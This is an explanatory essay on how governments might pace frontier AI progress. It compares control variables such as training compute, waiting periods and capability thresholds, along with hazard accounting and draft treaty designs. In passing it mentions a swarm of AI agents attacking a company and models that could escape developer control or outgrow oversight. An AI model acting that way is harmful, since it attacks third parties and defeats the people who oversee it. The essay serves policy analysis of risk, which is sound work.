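# Which variable to control in order to pace AI progress

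## What it means to choose a pace for AI progress

Pacing AI progress means choosing how soon companies develop or use AI systems of a given capability, without halting development. Proposals to slow or pause AI go back at least to 2023, but in 2026 people who build the systems took up the idea. In July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help create the means to do this. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must actually slow down. Heads of other large AI companies then joined the call, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). The "frontier" in Amodei's title means the models at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached.

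A rule can limit AI progress only by limiting a particular quantity, such as the number of computing operations in a training run or the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it. That quantity is the rule's control variable. The rule's final target is its purpose, usually a lower risk of serious harm, which a regulator can fail to achieve even while holding the control variable perfectly steady.

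### Where capability comes from

Four things make models more capable. The first is compute, the chips and running time used to train and run them, which engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. The second is algorithms, the methods of designing and training a model. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. The third is data, which includes text, code, and practice tasks with answers that a program can check. The fourth is research and engineering work, which people used to do alone and now increasingly do alongside AI models.

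These inputs partly substitute for one another, which makes trouble for anyone who wants to hold one of them down. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, picks out compute as the natural point of leverage, because frontier work needs a great deal of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain. Algorithmic research is much harder to watch or prevent. So if algorithms keep improving under a limit on compute, whatever compute escapes the limit becomes more and more potent. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

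Regulators could also set limits at each stage of a model's development. Researchers first train many smaller models to find out which changes are worth making at full size, and a rule could limit the compute for these experiments. The full-size model then goes through pretraining, a long run in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and a rule could cap the number of operations in that run. Further training turns the predictor into a usable assistant or agent, partly by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever scored well. At this stage, a regulator could limit compute again or require tests before the training continues.

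After that, the company's own staff start using the model, often before anyone outside can. This is called internal deployment, and one of its uses is building the next model. A rule could forbid that use for a time, or permit it only for models below some level of ability. The company then releases the model to customers, and a rule could set the date or conditions of release. Finally, the model spreads through the economy, where a rule could limit the number of users, the number of running copies, and what the model has permission to do.

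The stages overlap, since a company experiments on its next model while it sells the last one. But the choice of which stage to limit still matters a lot. A limit on release doesn't restrict internal deployment, and much of the worry in 2026 was about internal deployment.

### Recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects that idea with the newer term "recursive self-improvement", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised. The term refers to the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same.

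People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that AI is not there yet and may never be. Amodei later described a spectrum (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At one end is work companies have done for years, such as using models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code that filters data. At the other end, models would build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Unless its drafters specify which part of the spectrum it covers, a rule against recursive self-improvement bans either something routine or something that does not exist yet.

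Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code that the company merged into its software, but this is a weak measure of research speed because much of the code may be easy or unimportant. METR, an independent evaluation group, produced a better measure in a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would have in up to two years at the earlier rate, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. On a simple reading, the company would have made about 1.2 years of progress without that help. METR said the figure was substantially uncertain, and outsiders cannot check the evidence that METR found most useful because Anthropic redacted it.

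Some forecasts go further. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the odds that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calling the whole thing a "hype train". Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public when the METR report came out, and a company in that position benefits from appearing to make fast progress. Still, it would take a large error to explain away a doubling of measured progress entirely.

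If the loop takes hold, speed itself becomes a danger. Each better model shortens the work on the next, while testing, legislation and much of safety research are still limited by how fast people work. Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety work takes time, and developers fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Even if AI models do most of the safety research, the time available still matters.

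Amodei thinks the argument was wrong in 2023 but is correct today. In 2023 it was unclear how anyone would use the extra time, because models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anybody very well. Studying them for clues about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study. Amodei's essay attributes the change of mind to two developments. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mostly because AI was helping to build it, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

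### The letter of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier" says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities might then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need the option to gain time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. So its signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

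The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after publication, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Willison (2026) later cited 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By a rough count on the first day, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

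The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not say what a tool for pacing would limit, what evidence should trigger it, who would decide, or how long the limits would last. That vagueness is probably why so many could sign. One OpenAI signer wrote that they might want an indefinite ban on AI development in the near future, while another opposed stopping at all. In a clause-by-clause critique, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called "pace" a weasel word. Soares would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that far fewer people would have signed a text that said "stop".

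One reason to ask for the tools to pace AI before agreeing on their use is that governments could find it harder to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, examines how events and changes in AI development could make this happen.

### Three definitions, several quantities

Amodei's September essay is more specific than the letter. In it, pacing means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan has three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at global coordination. But the essay also calls for slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, and the second step includes limits on "the rate of unchecked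 AI progress". Slowing that rate is different from taking adequate time, because a company whose safety work went quickly could take adequate time without slowing down at all.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction, either the US alone or many countries together, build AIs that exceed a stated level of capability (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The paper offers four options, each of which limits something different. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The second sets minimum shares of a company's compute for serving customers and for openly published safety work, which leaves less for improving models. The third allows companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The fourth limits assessed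 risk itself, for instance to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues regard the first three as imperfect proxies for the fourth, and the fourth as the hardest to carry out well.

A hypothetical example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose a company's best model scores 40 on a capability index and gains 10 points a quarter. Models begin to need serious safeguards at 60, and at 80 they are very dangerous without them.

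| Rule | Reaches 60 after | Reaches 80 after | Time between 60 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 2 quarters |
| One-year pause now, then full speed | 6 quarters | 8 quarters | 2 quarters |
| Half speed throughout | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 4 quarters |

The pause and the half-speed rule delay level 80 by the same amount. Half speed leaves twice as long as the pause does for studying models that are worrying but not yet disastrous. Someone who fears level 60 would prefer the pause, because it delays that level longer. Amodei's "adequate time" fits no row of the table, because the company would move on whenever the evaluators were satisfied, whether that took one quarter or ten.

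### Pauses and ordinary safety rules

The example also shows why many advocates of pacing do not simply ask for a pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* bases its case on the claim that a pause does not maximise the time society has in the critical range of capabilities. Carlsmith likewise warns against picturing a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged, and prefers checks that apply again at each new level of capability, with a real way to pass them.

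The distinction between pacing and pausing is not clear-cut. Lifland and colleagues count a temporary pause as a form of pacing. In June 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as urging an industry-wide pause. By November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lifland disagrees and wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown, believing that it would take many years of delay to make the risk very low.

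Ordinary safety regulation is a test of whether a particular model is fit for use. If every model passes, progress runs as fast as before. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes rules of this kind that Amodei proposed in June 2026. Third parties would test models above a set amount of compute, and the state could block any that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. Amodei's November outline for legislation separates such rules from pacing. It lists risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators first, then a speed limit on self-improvement and pacing as separate principles. Strict enough safety rules would still set a pace, since developers would have to wait until their models could pass.

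### The case against pacing

Delay forgoes whatever good the delayed systems would have done. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out one version of this loss, counting only the interests of people now alive. If safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would greatly lengthen lives, then each year of waiting is worth it only if the risk of dying from AI falls by more than the ordinary risk of dying in that year. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is a few years at most, even if the initial danger is as high as 99%, because the choice depends on how fast the danger falls.

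Carlsmith estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million of 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% annual risk of catastrophes unrelated to AI that would end civilisation's prospects. On these figures, delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose interests count. Carlsmith concludes that this would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. This conclusion depends on whether researchers would use the time well, which nobody has measured. It also assumes a slowdown that binds everyone and ends when it should.

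The more practical worry is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and a country may too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual name for this problem, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that the name fits. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival races, racing makes sense. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and few benefits would justify that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and both sides can settle on going slow if each trusts the other to do the same. That trust is hard to establish, and the reasoning fails if one government thinks the danger isn't real.

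Some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, points out that the companies kept releasing stronger models after endorsing the idea. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison, objects that Anthropic uses its top model for frontier research while restricting others, which widens its lead. Howard opposes slowing down, but argues that a leading company that believes in it should bar itself from using its best model for such research and let everyone else have the model. Doubts about the companies' motives do not settle whether a slower pace would be safer, but they are a good reason to distrust any limit that only the companies can observe.

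A slowdown might also fail to produce the pace it was meant to. One objection in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* is that delay now could make later progress less smooth, because unused chips and ideas may pile up behind a limit (an "overhang") and produce a sudden jump when the limit ends. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears instead that progress would not resume. On this account, recent gains depend on a surge of investment, investors scare easily, and a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long stretch with little money or progress. That argument is strongest against a full stop. Companies that could keep selling their current models while delaying the next ones would lose less revenue, though investors have also paid for growth that any slowdown would delay.

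## Three tests for a control variable

Every plan for pacing AI picks a quantity to limit, and the plans disagree about which one. They all rest on the same argument, though. To defend a limit on some quantity X, its supporters have to show that:

1. Outsiders can observe X accurately, and early enough to act.
2. Holding X down slows capability, even after companies have adapted to the limit.
3. Slower growth in that kind of capability lowers the danger.

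If all three premises are true, limiting X lowers the danger. If any of them is false, the argument fails.

Each premise corresponds to a test. Measurability is whether someone other than the regulated company can observe X in time. Gameability is how far a company can stay within the limit while capability advances as before. A regulator wants gameability to be low. Safety relevance is how much the danger falls when the regulator holds X down.

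A limit can pass two of these tests and fail the third. If a rule capped the number of researchers at an AI company, inspectors could count them from payroll records, but the company could give the work to AI models, so the cap is easy to game. A limit on the discovery of better algorithms would slow capability gains if anyone could enforce it, but Carlsmith points out that algorithmic research is hard to monitor. A rule that slowed only the improvement of image generators might be easy to check and hard to evade without reducing the dangers that most worry advocates of pacing.

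The quantities closest to the final target tend to be the hardest to observe. The cap on assessed risk that Lifland and colleagues describe has perfect safety relevance because it limits the danger itself, but nobody can directly measure a company's monthly risk of catastrophe. Weitzman (1974) gives an older example in *Prices vs. Quantities*. Inspectors can hardly measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but they can easily check whether the mine has installed a particular anti-pollution technology. A regulator who relies on that check has to assume that the technology stops the seepage.

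*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pacing rules, lists what a regulator would have to observe under each of the AI Futures Project's options. To enforce a rule that allows only older models in AI research, the regulator must know which model the researchers are using. To enforce minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety, it must know how the company classifies its compute. This is hard because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research or as product improvement.

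Observation also has to be fast enough. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, doubts the "continuous" oversight in some congressional bills, because it relies on regular reports and a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. An accurate figure that arrives after the company has trained the next model can help assign blame, but it comes too late to be used for pacing that model's development.

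### Goodhart's law

A limit can fail even when everyone complies with it. The best-known account of how this happens comes from British monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the growth of the money supply, partly because past data showed fairly stable relations between the amount of money, incomes and interest rates. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as Goodhart (2006) words it. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

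At various times between 1973 and 1980, the Bank of England ran a scheme nicknamed "the corset". A bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate had to place money with the Bank of England and earn no interest on it, which made fast growth unprofitable. In *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), the Bank of England judged that the corset had largely contained the growth of wholesale deposits, the large sums that banks raise in financial markets, but had also tended to divert banking business into other channels. For instance, a company could issue a written promise to pay, have a bank guarantee it, and sell it to an investor outside the banking system. The company got its credit and the bank earned a fee, but the bank's deposits did not grow. The scheme therefore held down its control variable, deposit growth, while some of the lending it was meant to restrain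 continued elsewhere.

The same thing could happen with AI. Developers have generally made more capable models by using more operations in training, but that pattern comes from years when they had little reason to limit the number of operations. A cap would give them a strong reason to do so, and they would look for ways to improve models that the cap didn't cover.

A limit that companies can partly evade may still be worth having. Suppose a regulator halves X for the company in the earlier example, which gains 10 points a quarter on a capability index. The regulator expects the gain to fall to 5 points, but the company finds substitutes and gains 8. The limit has still slowed progress by a fifth, but every dangerous level will arrive sooner than the regulator planned for. Companies also take time to adapt, so the gain might be 5 points in the first quarter and 8 a year later. Early results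 are therefore a poor guide to a limit's gameability.

Regulators respond to targets too. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted history of the law, Goodhart notes that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it. They may change their own behaviour, or go easy on companies they can see are manipulating the figures, to claim success. A government that had announced a pace for AI would face the same temptation, which is a reason to have more than one body measure X.

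### State hazard and step hazard

Even a limit that companies can't game might not make anyone safer. That depends on where the danger comes from, and Gan's paper gives a useful way to account for this.

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time. If the cumulative hazard over a period is H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is

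P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and about an 11% probability of catastrophe. The probability is below 12% because a catastrophe can only happen once.

Gan takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom a distinction between two kinds of hazard. State hazard builds up with the time spent at a capability level. A model in use has some chance each month of doing something disastrous, and the longer people use it, the more chances it has. Step hazard comes from each advance to a higher level, because developers don't yet know the properties of the stronger model they are training. It depends on how far capability moves, whatever the speed. For a path from one capability level to another, before any protection from safety research,

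H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Here F is capability, h(F) is the state hazard per month at that level, t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit gained. Only t′(F) depends on speed. Slowing down increases t′(F), which on this accounting raises the total hazard unless something else changes.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose AI takes 18 months to cross a dangerous range of capability, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.5.

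| Case | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 49% |
| Half speed, 36 months, no added safety | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 58% |
| Half speed, 36 months, all hazard halved | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 35% |

Halving the speed makes the outcome worse by nine percentage points if nobody uses the extra time to reduce the hazards. If safety researchers use it to halve both hazards, the outcome improves by fourteen points. To break even, they have to reduce the hazards by about 21%.

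The same arithmetic applies to a single month of waiting. At the start of the full-speed path, an extra month adds 0.01 of state hazard, while 0.68 of hazard remains. Waiting lowers total hazard if the research done that month cuts all later hazard by more than about 1.5%. Near the end, when only 0.1 remains, the research would have to cut later hazard by more than 10%.

This complicates the argument, made by some advocates of pacing, that a steady slowdown is better than an early pause because it allows more time in the critical range of capabilities. Models in that range are the most informative to study, but they also have the highest state hazard. Whether the extra months are worthwhile depends on how much more researchers learn.

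Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei argues that AI risk depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, and rejects the idea that it is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, extra time can reduce the risk a lot. But Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with the companies' plans to use AI to speed up the work.

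Protection can also come from outside the AI companies, and Leicht's case for pacing rests mainly on this. If one company has a model that is very good at hacking, its rivals will probably match it, and eventually someone will publish a comparable model for anyone to download. Slower progress gives the people who defend computer systems longer to fix weaknesses before that happens. Leicht concludes that someone could oppose all substantive safety regulation and still favour pacing. The delay still reduces danger only if defenders use it to fix those weaknesses.

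The accounting assumes that step hazard does not depend on speed, which may be wrong. A fast advance could be more dangerous than a slow one over the same distance, perhaps because testers have less time with each model. If so, slowing down would also lower step hazard. In the example above, a slowdown with no added safety would break even by cutting step hazard from 0.5 to 0.32. Such an effect seems somewhat plausible, but it is a separate empirical claim, and supporters of a limit who rely on it should say so.

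### Overhang

Delay can also store up speed for later, in the form of an overhang of unused chips and algorithms.

Suppose a company's compute doubles every six months, and a rule forbids it from training stronger models for a year while it keeps buying chips. When the rule ends, the company has four times as much compute. In Gan's numerical scenario, research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so the company would restart at twice its old speed. It would reach the next level a year late, but later levels would arrive less than a year late. Better algorithms that researchers found during the year would shorten the delay further. Anyone who judged the rule by progress during that year would overestimate how much it had slowed AI.

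A company that races to catch up after a pause spends less time at each of the later levels, so less state hazard builds up there. Gan shows that an early pause can therefore lower the total risk even if safety researchers learn nothing, because waiting with a weak model adds less risk than hurrying past the dangerous ones avoids. This result assumes that speed doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the catch-up adds risk, which is what people who worry about overhangs have in mind. Carlsmith has a related worry that society will not have adapted to the built-up progress when it arrives.

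The size of an overhang depends on the control variable. A cap on the number of chips that companies own creates a smaller overhang than a cap on how they use those chips. How a limit ends also matters. In the example, after a year's wait the company needs only a quarter of its former share of compute for research to move at its old speed. A regulator could hold it to that share and require it to use the difference for safety research or customer service. This may be the hard part politically, because the company would have to accept a lasting limit on its research just when it expected the restriction to end.

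### What a rule fixes and what it leaves to vary

A regulator has to choose a rule before knowing how productive safety research will be or how cleverly companies will adapt. The standard economic approach to such choices comes from Weitzman's 1974 paper.

Weitzman's regulator wants firms to produce some good, such as clean air. Producing an amount q costs C(q) and brings a benefit B(q). The best amount is the one at which one more unit would cost as much as the benefit it brings. The regulator can order that amount, or it can set a price (for pollution, a tax) and let the firms decide how much to clean. The two methods would give the same result if the regulator knew both curves, but in practice it is unsure of the firms' costs. If cleaning turns out to be more expensive than expected, firms that face a price will clean less than the regulator planned, while firms under an order will clean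 the same amount and pay more for it.

Weitzman calculated the expected advantage of the price over the order as approximately

Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″).

σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit. C″, the slope of the marginal cost, is positive because each further unit costs more. B″, the slope of the marginal benefit, is negative because each further unit is worth less. The left term is what society loses because the amount of clean air varies, and the right term is what it saves when firms clean less when costs are high and more when they are low.

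If σ² = 4 and C″ = 1, a steep marginal benefit curve with B″ = −3 gives Δ = −6 + 2 = −4, so the order is better. A flatter curve with B″ = −0.5 gives Δ = −1 + 2 = 1, so the price is better. In general, the order is better when the marginal benefit curve is steeper than the marginal cost curve. The regulator's uncertainty about the *benefits* hurts both methods equally, so it doesn't affect the choice unless the errors about costs and benefits are related.

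Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest aircraft but leave the number of flights uncertain, and the rescue fails if there are too few. Ordering the flights directly is better, despite the waste. Climate change is the opposite case. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that the damage comes from the whole stock of carbon dioxide in the air, and five or ten years of emissions add only a tiny fraction to it. Somewhat higher or lower emissions in that period therefore make little difference, so economists who model the problem this way prefer a tax.

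Even without prices, a rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain, and Gan uses this principle to compare pacing rules. A cap on monthly hazard fixes the danger, at least if assessors can measure it, so the dates slip if safety research goes badly. Fixed shares of compute for research, safety and customers fix the dates, so the danger rises instead. A nine-month waiting period fixes the time between models but not how much stronger each one is. A cap on capability gains fixes the gains but not how long a company must hold back.

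Weitzman's reasoning suggests fixing the outcome where errors do the most harm. If danger climbs steeply past a certain capability, such as the point at which a model could escape its developer's control, a regulator should fix how far capability goes and accept uncertain dates. If danger rises gently, the regulator can fix something more convenient and tolerate some drift in capability. The outcomes where errors do the most harm are often the hardest for outsiders to observe, so a regulator may have to choose between controlling the right outcome imprecisely and using a proxy that can be controlled exactly.

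### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks that governments will probably try to pace AI soon, and that without a well-designed method they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or banning new models. The essay divides the better methods into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates are standards that a company must meet before it develops further. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given time. Most of the main candidates for a control variable fit one of these types.

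| Control variable | Leicht's type | What outsiders must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a training run | Input limit | The operations used in each run |
| Compute spent on capabilities research | Input limit | How a company divides its chips among research, safety and customers |
| Waiting periods and release dates | Closest to a speed limit | When the company finished a model, and when and how it began to use it |
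| Capability thresholds | Safety gate | Test results, and evidence that safeguards work |
| Speed of measured capability gains | Speed limit | The ability of the company's best model, released or not, over time |
| Breadth of deployment | None of the three | Users, running copies and permissions |

Leicht says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers. But Leicht thinks companies could game such limits fairly easily. Safety gates and speed limits act on something closer to the danger, so they depend on good tests of what a model can do. Leicht would combine all three types in sequence.

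Waiting periods don't fit neatly into this scheme. Like a speed limit, they lengthen the time between models, but they don't cap how much stronger the next model may be. If the company must also pass a safety test before the wait ends, the waiting period becomes a gate as well.

Limits on deployment fall outside the scheme because they restrict the use of AI, not its development. They can still lower state hazard substantially, since a model with fewer running copies and narrower permissions has fewer chances to do harm. But they don't directly lower step hazard, and a company that can't sell its newest model widely could use the spare chips to train a stronger one.

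## Limits on the compute of a training run

Several governments already impose legal duties based on the number of operations in a training run. A company can estimate this number before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists, which few other control variables allow.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every token passes through every parameter, the compute C for a training run is roughly

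C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic for one parameter and one token. Processing the token takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

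Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the estimate then counts only those.

An inspector can check such a figure against the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what companies must report under the EU's AI Act. The Commission accepts either the estimate above or a count that multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they reached. An H100, Nvidia's widely used AI chip, has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 25,000 H100s would take 90 days to perform 9.6 × 10^25 operations. A company that ran them for those 90 days but reported a tenth of the total would have accounted for only 9 days of use, and would have to explain the other 81.

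Deciding which operations count is harder. The Commission includes all compute that directly adjusts the model's parameters, plus the compute used to generate private training data. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, for exploratory research that only informs its staff, and for generating public synthetic data. The Commission tolerates an error of up to 30%.

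### Triggers, bans and rising ceilings

Most compute thresholds in law impose extra duties on companies that exceed them, but don't limit how large a model a company may train. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the largest training runs have probably passed it already.

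A ban on training runs above a compute threshold slows companies when they reach the threshold. It doesn't set a pace, because capability then rises as fast as better algorithms, data and techniques allow.

A ceiling that rises on a schedule sets a pace, at least for compute. A government could allow runs of 10^26 operations this year and 2 × 10^26 next year. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI, so a yearly doubling would slow the growth of compute a lot. It would slow the growth of capability by less, as calculated below.

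### A ban with inspectors

The strictest detailed design is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would have the US and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. *The Closing Window* points out that slowing AI, rather than halting it, would require largely the same mechanisms.

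| Training run | Status under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Free of oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Illegal |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 | Illegal |

The ban would cover training runs more than about a hundredth the size of today's largest. It would even have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they want a safety margin in case algorithms improve. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

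Before a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

None of this would work if companies could train on hidden chips, so within 120 days every country in the coalition would have to move all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On optimistic assumptions, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a legal unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably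 locate data centres with 10,000 chips, but that finding clusters with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

The treaty would also restrict research. Monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect forbidden work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 16 H100s today would in three years take less than one, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. A single discovery can also reduce the necessary compute as much as several years of gradual progress would. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about 7.2.

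Scher and colleagues point to precedents in treaties that capped the tonnage of warships and the yield of nuclear tests. They accept that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020. It does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A government cap set in 2020 at GPT-3's level of training compute would have allowed both models.

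Researchers describe such gains in terms of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, a run of C operations after t years has an effective compute of

E = a^t × C.

To keep E at its starting level, a regulator has to divide the cap by a every year.

Estimates of a vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, gives a central estimate of 6 and a range of 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. It measures how quickly others can match a capability that some model has already reached. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance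 that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still found sources that disagreed by an order of magnitude.

The next table applies these figures to a cap of 10^26 operations, on the assumption that training compute would keep growing fivefold a year without a cap. The pace is the growth of effective compute, in factors of ten per year.

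| Yearly efficiency gain | Pace left under a fixed cap | Cap that holds effective compute level after 1 year | After 2 years | Yearly change in the ceiling to halve the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30% | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Up 58% |
| 3× | 41% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Up 29% |
| 10× | 59% | 10^25 | 10^24 | Down 29% |
| 50× | 71% | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | Down 68% |

On Ho's best guess of how fast efficiency improves, a fixed cap on training compute would let progress continue at 59% of its present pace. To hold effective compute level, the regulator would have to cut the cap by more than a sixth every month. Even just halving the pace would require lowering the cap each year. A cap that halves the pace changes by a factor of √(5/a) a year, where a is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, so it can rise only if a is less than 5.

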